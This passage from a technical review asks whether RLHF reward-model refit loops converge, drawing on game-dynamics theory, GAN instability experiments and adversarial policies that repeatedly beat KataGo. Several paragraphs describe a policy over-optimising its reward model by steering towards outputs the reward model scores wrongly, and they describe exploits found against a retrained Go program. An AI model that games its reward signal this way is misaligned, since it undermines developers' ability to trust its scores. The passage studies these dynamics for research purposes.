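Their theorem covers methods whose steps shrink towards zero at a suitable rate and whose gradient noise averages out. These methods eventually track the continuous-time flow, so if they start near one of its attractors, they converge to it with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided the steps are small enough. This applies to extragradient, alternating updates, any fixed number of steps per side, and methods that estimate gradients from the objective's values alone. Extragradient converges in the exact xy game, but only because the circles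 don't attract nearby trajectories, so a small correction to each step is enough to turn them into inward spirals.

A second example has a solution near (0.08, 0.4), but an unstable cycle surrounds it and repels trajectories that approach from outside. Averaging over time does not help, because in both examples the average settles at a point that is not a solution. These objectives lack the linearity that makes averages converge to a solution in zero-sum games between mixtures.

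The theorem applies best to a loop that interleaves small updates to the policy and the reward model. It doesn't cover methods that compute a full best response, and a refit round is closer to those. Hsieh and colleagues also say their examples don't show that such attractors are the main cause of failure in GAN training.

### Networks and policies

A policy's expected score is the sum over answers of π(y)R(y), which is linear in the answer probabilities and linear in the scores. Network weights determine both, and neither depends linearly on its weights. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, study this arrangement in zero-sum form and call it a hidden bilinear game. In the simplest case, player 1's weights θ produce a probability f(θ), player 2's weights φ produce a probability g(φ), and the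 equilibrium is f = p, g = q. Gradient play follows

dθ/dt = −v(g − q)∇f(θ) and dφ/dt = v(f − p)∇g(φ),

where the constant v depends on the payoffs. Player 1's weights always move along the gradient of f or directly against it, so they slide back and forth on a single curve, and the value of f is enough to identify where on the curve they are. That reduces a system with any number of weights to two numbers, f and g. Those two numbers have a conserved quantity, like the distance from equilibrium in the xy game, so from suitable starting points play is typically periodic. With more than two strategies per player, play can be recurrent instead.

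Flokas and colleagues also find that, from a non-negligible set of starting points, training can stop where ∇f or ∇g is zero even though the probabilities are wrong. This doesn't happen in the small games. With discrete steps the conserved quantity grows, as the squared distance did in the xy game. Flokas and colleagues also prove that in some cases the average over time recovers the equilibrium. A refit loop shares the hidden structure, but it isn't zero-sum, and it has some curvature on both sides that these games lack.

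Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, drop the zero-sum assumption and study policy gradient, a family of reinforcement learning methods that adjust a policy's parameters to improve its expected return. Two players jointly steer a system whose next state is a linear function of its current state and their actions. Each player's loss is quadratic in the state and in its own action. With one player, policy gradient provably finds the best policy. With several, they show that the only points where every player's gradient is zero are Nash equilibria, so training can't settle anywhere else. They also show that if an equilibrium is a saddle, attracting in some directions and repelling in others, players who start at random near it almost surely don't converge to it, however small their steps. An equilibrium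 can repel because the definition of a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from one player moving alone. When both players are slightly away from it, their responses can reinforce each other, as in the game where each player doubles the other's choice.

To find out how common this is, they sampled 1,000 random systems for each of many cost settings, with a two-dimensional state and two parameters per player. Depending on the setting, between 0% and 25% of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient avoids. With one form of control for the second player, the share was at least 5% across all the cost settings they tried, but they found no such games when they fixed the costs and varied that form. In two of the games with such an equilibrium, they started both players close to it, and both times play moved away to a limit cycle whose average was not the equilibrium.

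Like a refit loop, these games are general-sum, though a reward model fits labels and doesn't steer a physical system. When the players' costs are exactly opposed, the problem doesn't occur near an equilibrium. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves convergence from any suitable start when one player leads with a form of gradient step and the other follows. Policy gradient therefore has the most difficulty when the two sides' interests only partly conflict.

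### The cost of finding a stable point

These results all concern particular ways of updating. A better algorithm might still find the stable point of a refit loop, since Perdomo and colleagues' condition (ρ below 1) guarantees only that plain retraining works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when ρ is even slightly above 1, no algorithm is likely to find a stable point efficiently in every case.

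Their result uses a class of problems called PPAD, in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. The standard picture is a huge network of one-way streets in which every junction has at most one street in and one street out. If you know one dead end, there must be another, and you could find it by following the streets. But the route may pass through exponentially many junctions, and nobody knows a general shortcut. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in this class and a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game is PPAD-complete. Nobody has proved that fast algorithms for these problems don't exist, but most computer scientists doubt that they do.

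Let δ be the required precision, meaning that a model is acceptable if the improvement predicted from the gradient is at most δ for every allowed change. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an acceptable model is PPAD-complete even when ρ is at most 1 + δ/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for δ = 0.001 and about 1.007 for δ = 0.0001. This holds even when the loss is squared error and the data shift as an affine function of the model (a linear function plus a constant).

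The idea behind the proof is to hide a known hard problem inside the distribution map. Take a loss for which retraining simply returns the data's average, so that if the data's average is g(x) when model x is in use, the next model is g(x). Then choose a map T whose fixed point, a point with T(x) = x, is hard to find, and set

g(x) = (1 − s)x + sT(x)

for a small s. Since g(x) − x = s(T(x) − x), the two maps have the same fixed points, and a model that retraining moves by at most δ is one that T moves by at most δ/s. If T stretches distances by a factor of at most K, then g stretches them by at most 1 + sK, and in this construction that factor is ρ. A small s therefore brings ρ as close to 1 as desired and leaves the hard problem intact, provided the required precision tightens in proportion. Each round of such a loop changes the model only slightly, so small changes between rounds don't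 show that a loop is near a stable point.

The problem stays tractable when ρ is only slightly above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ when ρ exceeds 1 by at most roughly δ⁴. They also cite a 2025 result by Diakonikolas that allows an excess proportional to δ, but with a running time polynomial in 1/δ. The hardness result also starts at an excess proportional to δ, so the two thresholds differ only by a constant factor.

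When ρ is exactly 1, plain retraining can fail to converge, but a small modification can fix this. For example, if retraining turns x into −x and the starting model is 1, the models alternate between 1 and −1. Halpern iteration instead averages each retrained model with the starting model, which gets less weight each time. If those weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the method produces the sequence 1, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5, ..., which converges to the stable point at 0.

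Another of their results concerns the number of refits rather than computing time. Suppose an algorithm can repeatedly choose any model, deploy it, retrain once on the resulting data and observe the outcome. For some distribution maps with ρ only slightly above 1, any such algorithm needs a number of refits that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even at a fixed precision. This holds whether or not PPAD problems have fast algorithms. These maps can't be affine, because an algorithm could reconstruct an affine map of d parameters from d + 1 well-chosen refits.

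One response is to add regularisation until ρ falls below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can remove the stable points worth having. The equivalent in a refit loop is a larger KL penalty, which helps the loop settle, but on a policy that has gained less from training.

These worst-case results show that every efficient method fails on some distribution maps, which the proofs construct for that purpose. A real loop's map comes from a policy optimising a learned score, and nothing suggests that it encodes a hard PPAD problem. Neural networks violate the strong convexity assumption, but dropping it only enlarges the class of problems, so the hardness result still holds. The result also covers only the search for a single stable model, and Farina and Perdomo show that mixtures of models avoid the hardness.

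### How often random games fail to settle

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated pairs of learners on games with 50 moves per player and randomly drawn payoffs. They controlled the correlation Γ between the two players' payoffs, where −1 makes the game zero-sum and 0 makes the payoffs unrelated. Each player keeps a score for every move. At each step, the player multiplies the old scores by 1 − α, adds what each move would have earned against the opponent's current mix of moves, and then plays each move with probability proportional to exp(β × score). So α is the rate of forgetting, and β sets how strongly players favour moves with higher scores.

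Galla and Farmer map the stable and unstable regions, simulating at least ten random games for each point, but they don't give an overall failure rate. Play mostly converged when the game was close to zero-sum and memory was short. When payoffs were unrelated and memory was long, play mostly ended in limit cycles or in chaos, where tiny differences in the starting point grow until play is unpredictable. The most complicated chaos appeared at a payoff correlation of about −0.6 with long memory. Some runs followed a complicated path for a long time and then suddenly settled, so slow convergence can look like a cycle in a short experiment.

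Near an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the players' influence on each other only rotates a disturbance, as in the xy game, and forgetting damps it. If the payoffs aren't exactly opposed, that influence can also make the disturbance grow, and weak forgetting can't offset the growth.

For large games and slow learning, Galla and Farmer calculate that stability at a given Γ depends only on the ratio α/β, with higher ratios more stable. A KL-penalised policy has the same exponential form as the players' strategies, with β = 1/λ. If it restarts from π₀ each round, it keeps nothing from earlier reward models, so α = 1 and the ratio is λ. If each round's penalty is measured from the previous round's policy, α = 0 and the ratio is 0. Small penalties and continued training therefore both lower the ratio, towards instability. Only the direction of this effect carries over to refitting reward models,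 because the reward model doesn't learn by this rule and the payoffs are on a different scale.

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) finds in simulations that cycles and chaos become more likely as the number of players grows. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017), also using simulations, finds that chaos can occur even with two players and two moves each.

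A refit loop that trains both sides to completion is closer to best-response play, which this literature calls best-reply play. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) counts how often best replies form cycles across all possible two-player games. Cycles become dominant as the number of moves grows and as the players' payoffs become more opposed. Their presence predicts non-convergence in six learning algorithms supported by experiments with people.

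We can calculate the size of this effect when players strictly alternate best replies. If the two players' payoffs are independent and random, each new best reply is equally likely to be any of the N moves. The players keep making new moves until one player's best reply is a move that player has made before. If it is the player's most recent move, play has settled, and if it is an earlier one, play repeats the same loop forever. In a zero-sum game, play can settle only if some pair of moves are best replies to each other, and the probability that a random game has such a pair is (N!)²/(2N − 1)!.

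| Moves per player | Independent payoffs: share of runs that settle | Zero-sum: highest possible share that settles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 67% |
| 10 | 48% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 23% | about 10⁻²⁷ |

Zero-sum games are thus the worst case for best replies and the most stable case for Galla and Farmer's slow, forgetful learners. The difference is that slow learners can settle on a mixture of moves, whereas a best reply is always a single move. A refit loop lies between the two, because its KL penalty keeps the policy a mixture, though one close to a single move when λ is very small.

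The order of moves can also matter. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* that when players take turns in a fixed order, best replies reach a pure equilibrium, where each player sticks to a single move, in a vanishingly small fraction of large games. When the order is random, they reach one in almost all large games that have one. Randomising the order can't help a loop with only two players, though, because a player who moves twice in a row just repeats its best reply, so any order amounts to taking turns.

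None of these percentages estimates how often refit loops cycle, because random payoffs lack the structure of a real refit game. Similar answers usually get similar scores, and human preferences stay roughly the same from one round to the next, so successive reward models agree on most answers. The policy and the reward model are also only partly opposed. When the policy improves in ways people prefer, the reward model can still predict their judgements well. When the policy gains by finding the reward model's errors, the reward model does worse, and the game becomes more like a purely competitive one, where best replies cycle most.

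## Experiments on GANs, from toy data to large image models

The theorems show that two networks training against each other can fail to settle, and GAN experiments show what such failures look like in practice. There are four different outcomes, though researchers often call all of them instability. In circling, the parameters of both networks go round an equilibrium without getting closer to it. In mode hopping, the generator moves from one cluster of outputs to another as the discriminator catches up, without covering them all. In mode collapse, the generator produces only part of the variety in the real data, and this can continue after training has otherwise settled. In divergence, parameters or losses grow until the outputs are useless. Someone looking at a few samples would notice divergence but could easily miss mode collapse, because each sample may look fine on its own.

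### Eight clusters on a ring

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a small GAN on two-dimensional data made up of eight tight clusters, equally spaced around a circle. With standard training, the generator put most of its output on one cluster at a time, moved around the circle from cluster to cluster, and never converged to a fixed distribution.

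For a fixed discriminator, the generator's best response is to put all its output on the point with the highest score, so each generator step is a partial move towards one point. The discriminator then learns to score that point low, and the generator moves to whichever other cluster now scores highest. This is the same cycle as in the best-response version of the xy game, with clusters in place of corners. A policy can cycle in the same way if its best response to each new reward model is a narrow set of answers, though the KL penalty discourages such narrow responses.

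Metz and colleagues changed what the generator trains against. Before each generator update, they simulate K further discriminator steps with the generator held still, and the generator then lowers

f_K(θ_G, θ_D) = f(θ_G, θ_D^K),

where f is the usual GAN objective and θ_D^K holds the discriminator's parameters after those K steps. The real discriminator then takes one ordinary step, and the simulated ones are thrown away. Because θ_D^K depends on the generator, the gradient has two parts:

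df_K/dθ_G = ∂f/∂θ_G + (∂f/∂θ_D^K)(dθ_D^K/dθ_G).

The first part is the ordinary gradient, computed with the later discriminator. The second part accounts for how the discriminator changes in response to the generator. If the generator narrows its output, the simulated discriminator learns to reject that output, which raises the generator's loss. With K = 0 this is standard GAN training. With K = 10, the generator's samples quickly spread over all eight clusters and stayed there.

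They also tested which part of the gradient stabilizes training. When the two networks took equal numbers of steps, removing the second part, which anticipates the discriminator's reaction, made no difference, and both versions needed three simulated steps to become stable. The problem is so simple that the discriminator probably came close to its optimum each time, and the second part vanishes at the optimum. When the generator took five steps for every discriminator step, the full version needed five simulated steps and the reduced version needed ten. Anticipating the discriminator's reaction helped most when the discriminator lagged behind. A refit loop has a much longer lag, since the policy takes thousands of steps between refits.

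The next test counted modes directly. Each image combined three handwritten digits, one per colour channel, giving 1,000 possible combinations. A classifier identified how many of these appeared among 25,600 generated images. Networks of reasonable size covered all 1,000 without any look-ahead, so Metz and colleagues shrank the networks until collapse appeared. The table gives the average number of combinations covered.

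| Discriminator size relative to generator | No look-ahead | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Looking one step ahead didn't reliably help. The drop from 628 to 524 is within the noise, but one step also gave a worse match to the real data on a separate test of digit colours. Metz and colleagues suspect that looking one step ahead made training oscillate.

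Their experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, shows that mode collapse can easily go unnoticed. Samples from the generators looked equally good with and without look-ahead. The researchers then searched each generator's random inputs for the one whose output best matched a given training image. The generator trained with ten steps of look-ahead gave the best match of the four versions for 61% of the images, and the standard one for less than 1%. The standard generator had apparently lost whole regions of the data.

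### From a spiral to a cycle to a fixed point

The outcome can also depend on the update rule alone. Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, trained a GAN with one layer per network on CIFAR-10. The generator adds one learned image g to random noise, and the discriminator is a logistic classifier with weights d. This generator can't produce realistic images, so the experiment tests only the dynamics. All runs used a step size of 0.2 and started near the equilibrium, where g and d are both close to 0. Simultaneous gradient steps spiralled outwards, and alternating steps fell into a stable cycle. Extragradient, which takes a trial step and then moves from the original point using the trial point's gradient, converged. The pattern was the same with batches of 1, 10 or 100 images.

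Grimmer and colleagues then added a penalty of (α/2)‖g‖² to the generator's loss and a matching penalty on d to the discriminator's. As α increased, simultaneous training went from divergence to a limit cycle, which then shrank and became a single point somewhere between α = 0.4 and α = 0.6.

This change is a Hopf bifurcation. If the damping rate a at an equilibrium is slightly negative, small disturbances grow. Farther from the equilibrium, nonlinear effects can balance this growth, and play then settles into a limit cycle. As the penalty raises a towards zero, the growth weakens, so the two balance closer to the equilibrium and the cycle shrinks. When a passes zero, the cycle has shrunk to the equilibrium, which now attracts nearby trajectories.

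Mathematicians call this version supercritical. In the subcritical version, a stable equilibrium sits inside a cycle that repels trajectories on both sides. As a falls towards zero, this cycle closes in on the equilibrium. Slightly too little damping causes only a small, steady oscillation in the supercritical case. In the subcritical case, training can recover from small disturbances but move away from the equilibrium after a larger one. Grimmer and colleagues build polynomial games that show each kind.

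Their GAN results need a caveat, though. In a two-parameter version, the real data and the noise are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and they report that training with steps of 0.2 settles only once α exceeds about 0.269. But near the equilibrium, the objective they print is, apart from a constant and the penalties,

gd/2 − d²/4.

The second term gives the discriminator curvature. With α = 0, the eigenvalues are about −0.25 ± 0.43i, so steps of 0.2 should converge without any penalty. If that term has the opposite sign, the threshold is 0.269, which suggests that the simulation ran with the sign of the objective reversed. The CIFAR-10 game, as written, has the same damping term. The experiments therefore illustrate how a penalty can make an unstable game converge, but they are weak evidence that ordinary GANs of this kind are unstable without one.

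Becker, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, calculate where the transitions fall for a different GAN. Their discriminator is a kernel method, which builds its score out of smooth bumps of width σ, and very wide neural networks behave similarly. The generator has no network and simply moves its points. Let λ be the strength of the penalty on the discriminator, and let η_g and η_d be the learning rates of the generator and the discriminator. With one generated point near one real point, each of weight 1, their result simplifies so that the eigenvalues that matter for one update are 1 − η_dν, with

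ν = λ/2 ± √(λ²/4 − η_g/(η_dσ²)).

When σ is above (2/λ)√(η_g/η_d), the square root is real and the generated point moves to the real one without oscillating. Below that threshold, the root is imaginary and the point oscillates as it closes in. Below σ = √(η_g/λ), it diverges. With λ = 0.5 and both learning rates at 0.01, the two thresholds are 4 and 0.14. Without the penalty (λ = 0), the point diverges at every σ.

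Most of the fastest convergence occurred in the oscillating region. When the square root in the formula is imaginary, both components shrink at rate λ/2, but when it is real, one always shrinks more slowly. A refit loop that oscillates for several rounds could therefore be converging about as fast as its settings allow, and a short experiment might not be enough to distinguish this from a lasting cycle.

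The general result also covers several generated points near one real point. If their combined weight exceeds the real point's, the equilibrium is unstable at every learning rate, because the discriminator pushes the surplus away. This may be part of why a generator that crowds onto one cluster of the ring can't stay there. In simulations with small learning rates, the predicted rates closely matched training. But the analysis covers only behaviour close to equilibrium and assumes that the real points are far apart.

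### Measured rotation in working GANs

These games are so small that their results may not hold for real networks. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) tested whether rotation also occurs in GANs that produce images. They trained a standard GAN, with the generator objective that practitioners prefer, and a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty. The datasets were handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a mixture of two Gaussians.

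One of their measurements uses a straight line from a network's initial parameters to the best parameters the run found. They compute the angle between this line and the combined gradient of both players at points along the line. If the end point only attracts, the gradient lines up with the line and changes sign just past the end point. If play only rotates, the gradient is at right angles to the line, except for a bump in the angle close to the end point. They also compute the largest eigenvalues at the end point, which directly give the rates of damping and rotation.

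Every kind of GAN showed the bump on every dataset, and the eigenvalues had large imaginary parts. In most cases the real parts also showed attraction, so the networks were rotating and converging at the same time. The eigenvalues of the Wasserstein GAN lay further on the attracting side than those of the standard GAN, which were closer to pure rotation. Berard and colleagues chose the end points for their sample quality, so the measurements show that points with good samples usually attract, but not that training would always end at one. A few end points were unstable but still gave samples of similar quality.

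They then checked whether the end points were Nash equilibria. The generator was always at a saddle point instead, so its loss could still fall in at least one direction with the discriminator held fixed. In the standard GAN on CIFAR-10, the discriminator was at a saddle point too.

Berard and colleagues explain how a point like this can be stable with a small game between a generator with two parameters and a discriminator with one, φ. If u and w are the distances of the generator's parameters from the stable point, gradient play close to it follows

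du/dt = u + φ, dw/dt = 2φ − 2w, dφ/dt = −5u − 4w.

If φ is fixed at 0, u grows exponentially, because the generator gains by moving away. But when u is positive, φ falls, and once φ is negative enough, it pulls u back. The full system of three equations converges. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a saddle, which rolls off if the saddle is still but can stay in the middle if the saddle rotates fast enough.

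The stability therefore depends on the discriminator reacting while the generator is still close. In a refit loop, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so the policy would not stay near a similar point. It would keep moving in the direction that raises its score, and would be very different by the time the reward model was refit. Stable GAN training is thus weaker evidence than it seems that a refit loop would be stable, even when the two games have similar payoffs.

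### Late collapse in BigGAN

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) scaled GANs up much further. Its BigGAN models generate images in the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The paper measured quality with the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the generated images confidently and the images vary across categories. BigGAN raised the best published score at 128×128 pixels from 52.5 to 166.5, but scaling up also made training unstable.

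| Batch size | Model | Inception Score | Training before collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Earlier baseline | 52.5 | No collapse in 1,000,000 iterations |
| 1,024 | Same network | 63.0 | No collapse in 1,000,000 iterations |
| 2,048 | Same network | 76.9 | 732,000 iterations |
| 2,048 | Layers 50% wider | 93.0 | About 295,000 iterations |
| 2,048 | Wider, with further changes | 99.3 | About 165,000 iterations |

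For the models that collapsed, Brock and colleagues reported scores from copies saved just before the collapse. The score of 166.5 came from a deeper model and a sampling trick that gives up some variety for better individual images. During the collapse, quality fell from its peak to its lowest value within a few hundred iterations.

"Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis" looks for the cause of training collapse in the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify its input in different directions. In a few generator layers, the largest singular value grew throughout training and exploded at collapse. Capping it stopped the explosion but not the collapse. Constraining the discriminator prevented collapse but made the images much worse. A penalty on the discriminator's slope at real images, at the usual strength of 10,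 stabilized training but lowered the Inception Score by 45%. At a strength of 1, the lowest that still prevented sudden collapse, the score fell by 20%. Other ways of restraining the discriminator led to the same trade-off between stability and image quality. The best models came from letting training become unstable and stopping before it collapsed.

*Spectral Regularization for Combating Mode Collapse in GANs* (2019) examines GANs with spectral normalisation, which rescales each weight matrix so that its largest singular value is 1. Many of the discriminator's other singular values also stayed close to 1 in healthy runs, but dropped sharply in runs with mode collapse. The drop and the collapse always occurred together, across model sizes and datasets. This doesn't show which causes the other, but a discriminator that responds to few directions would plausibly have trouble detecting what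 the generator leaves out.

Brock and colleagues also restarted runs from copies saved 10,000 or 20,000 iterations before a collapse and changed one thing at a time. Doubling both learning rates caused immediate collapse, though training that began at those rates was normally stable. Slowing the generator delayed collapse, sometimes by more than 100,000 iterations, but the generator's quality stopped improving. Slowing the discriminator caused immediate collapse. The discriminator stayed stable when they froze the generator, but the generator collapsed immediately when they froze the discriminator, whose loss rose above 300 from a normal range of 0 to 3.

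The frozen discriminator is the closest GAN equivalent to one round of a refit loop. Metz and colleagues found something similar on their ring of clusters when they trained the generator against five saved discriminators at once. The longer they waited between replacing them, the less stable training became, until it diverged. Their explanation is that a discriminator is accurate only near the samples it trained on, so the generator exploits the regions where the old ones are wrong. Overoptimisation of a reward model has the same cause. However, neither generator had anything like the KL penalty, so a policy should be slower to move away from the samples its reward model was trained on.

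Memorisation was probably part of BigGAN's problem. Its discriminator classified over 98% of the training images correctly but only 50–55% of new ones, which is little better than guessing. On a much larger collection of 292 million images, training with the same methods stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations. Other differences between the datasets could also explain the greater stability, but the result suggests that training a scorer on too few examples makes the game less stable. That would be a concern for reward models, because human comparisons are expensive to collect.

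### How much of the instability remains

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, argue that GANs no longer deserve their reputation for being hard to train. They returned to the 1,000 combinations of digits, using small modern networks. With a slope penalty on real images only, as in BigGAN's experiments, training diverged early with both of the loss functions they tried. Adding the same penalty on generated images made training stable with both. The classic loss still covered only 693 of the 1,000 combinations, while the other loss covered them all. The added penalty stopped the divergence, but preventing mode collapse also required changing the loss.

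The loss that covered everything is the relativistic loss, which trains the discriminator on the difference between its scores for a real image and a generated one. With the usual choice of function, this is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model, applied to pairs in which the real image always wins. In the classic loss, one boundary can separate all real images from all generated ones, so the generator can succeed by moving its whole output just past that boundary. Comparing each generated image with a real one prevents this. A reward model's loss also uses pairs, but these usually contain two of the policy's own answers, so the loss doesn't compare the policy with a fixed sample of good answers in the same way.

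Huang and colleagues also prove that the relativistic loss converges near the equilibrium with either of the two slope penalties alone. In their experiment, however, training with this loss and only the penalty on real images still diverged, and no penalty strength between 0.1 and 100 prevented it. The proof doesn't apply early in training, when the network is far from equilibrium. When training diverged, the discriminator's slope at generated images exploded, which a penalty on real images does little to prevent. Likewise, the other local results, including those of Mescheder and colleagues and of Becker and colleagues, show that training can stay near an equilibrium, but not that it will get there.

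With both penalties in place, Huang and colleagues removed the many special techniques from StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator, and rebuilt it with newer network designs. On 256×256 pictures of faces, this lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance from 3.78 to 2.75 at the same network size. This measure compares the statistics of real and generated images, and lower is better. They also report better results than StyleGAN2 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and results that compare well with diffusion models, the main rival method. They note that training still often fails if there is no suitable slope penalty, if it uses momentum or a higher learning rate, or if either network has normalisation layers.

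Divergence and mode dropping are therefore much easier to avoid than they were in 2016, at least at the scales that Huang and colleagues tested. It is less clear whether the rotation is gone, because their experiments measure loss curves, coverage and image quality, not how the parameters move. The methods that work probably only damp the rotation to a tolerable level, since the players' payoffs are still opposed.

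In these experiments, GANs produced good samples without converging. BigGAN's best images came from runs that later collapsed, and Berard and colleagues' generators produced good images at points that were not equilibria. Brock and colleagues could stop training BigGAN at the right moment because they scored its images with a fixed classifier that the generator didn't train against. In a refit loop, the reward model's score can't be used this way because the policy trains on it, so developers would need fresh human judgements to tell which round produced the best policy.

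## Game-playing agents retrained against their exploiters

Some experiments on game-playing programs follow a refit loop's schedule more closely than GAN training does, because one side stays fixed while the other trains. Researchers freeze a strong program, train an opponent to exploit it, retrain the program against that opponent, and then train a new exploiter. The program corresponds to the reward model and the exploiter to the policy.

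### Two exploits in KataGo

The best-studied case is Go, in which two players place stones on a 19×19 board, capture groups by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human, learned the game by playing against itself (self-play). Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. The amount of search before each move is measured in visits.

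Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the weights. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it won more often.

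Their first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

Repeating the attack on the patched version of KataGo produced a different exploit. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting well beyond human level. At ten million visits, where one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the same adversary loses to amateurs, who can stop the attack by capturing the small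 group first.

In most of the games it lost this way, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won by steering play into positions where this learned estimate was wrong. A policy that over-optimises a reward model similarly moves towards outputs that the reward model scores wrongly.

### Retraining KataGo

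In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

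Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed two more rounds of this contest. The table gives compute in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day on one Nvidia V100 processor.

| KataGo network | Win rate of the new ring attack at 4,096 visits | Extra training for the attack (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | 97% | 2,223, from scratch |
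| May 2023 | 47% | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 1,098 |
| May 2024 | 75% | 293 |

Each round of retraining worked against the attacks it targeted. The December 2023 attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% when it faced the May 2024 network. But after each round a new version of the ring attack succeeded, and the last version took the least compute. Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that KataGo would take too much compute to exploit after much more retraining, and the table shows no sign of that by May 2024. Compute isn't a clean measure of difficulty here, though, because both later attacks started from the May 2023 adversary and their training schedules differed. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December 2023 attack took so much compute because of a slow schedule and an unlucky choice of shape, not because that network was harder to exploit.

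They also found an exploit that didn't involve rings. It started from an early copy of the original adversary that hadn't yet learned the ring attack. KataGo gave away two stones, apparently expecting to take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 network and none of 200 against the May 2024 network, which had trained on positions from the attack.

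### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Ring positions made up well under 1% of KataGo's official training games, so a larger share might have worked better. Tseng and colleagues therefore ran their own training loop for nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo until its results stopped improving, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the previous adversary further against the new KataGo, stopping when it won most games at a chosen level of search or used up its training budget.

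| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Most visits KataGo used in attack training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Finding an attack took about 18 times as much compute as defending against it. The compute needed to find an attack also seems to have grown. The second attack took 439 GPU-days to reach 1,024 visits, while the ninth took 1,005 GPU-days to reach 512. Part of the increase arose because KataGo used a stronger method of choosing moves during attack training from the fourth round onwards.

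With at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo usually beat every earlier adversary as well as the latest one. Tseng and colleagues credit this to the training data, which still included the games from all previous rounds. Each new adversary could generally beat the older versions of KataGo too. Both sides kept improving against their past opponents while KataGo remained exploitable, so the process neither converged nor cycled back to old exploits. The ninth adversary, which KataGo never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

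All nine adversaries captured a ring, and their attacks differed mainly in the ring's size and position and the shape of the group inside it. A person who can defend against one version can almost certainly defend against them all, but KataGo had to learn to defend against each more or less separately.

A program may still be exploitable when an adversary trained against it fails. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the versions of KataGo they trained on, which made those versions look robust. The ninth adversary then beat all of those versions, even at high levels of search. Likewise, if the policy finds no new way to fool the reward model in a refit round, the optimiser may just not have searched hard enough.

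Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries against the final KataGo without access to the intermediate versions. Both found ring attacks, and they won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The original attack had worked at ten million visits, so the nine rounds gave some protection. They also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The original version won 66% of its games against the final one at 4,096 visits.

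Replacing the network's architecture didn't remove the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but a ring attack still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes.

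### Cycles in self-play

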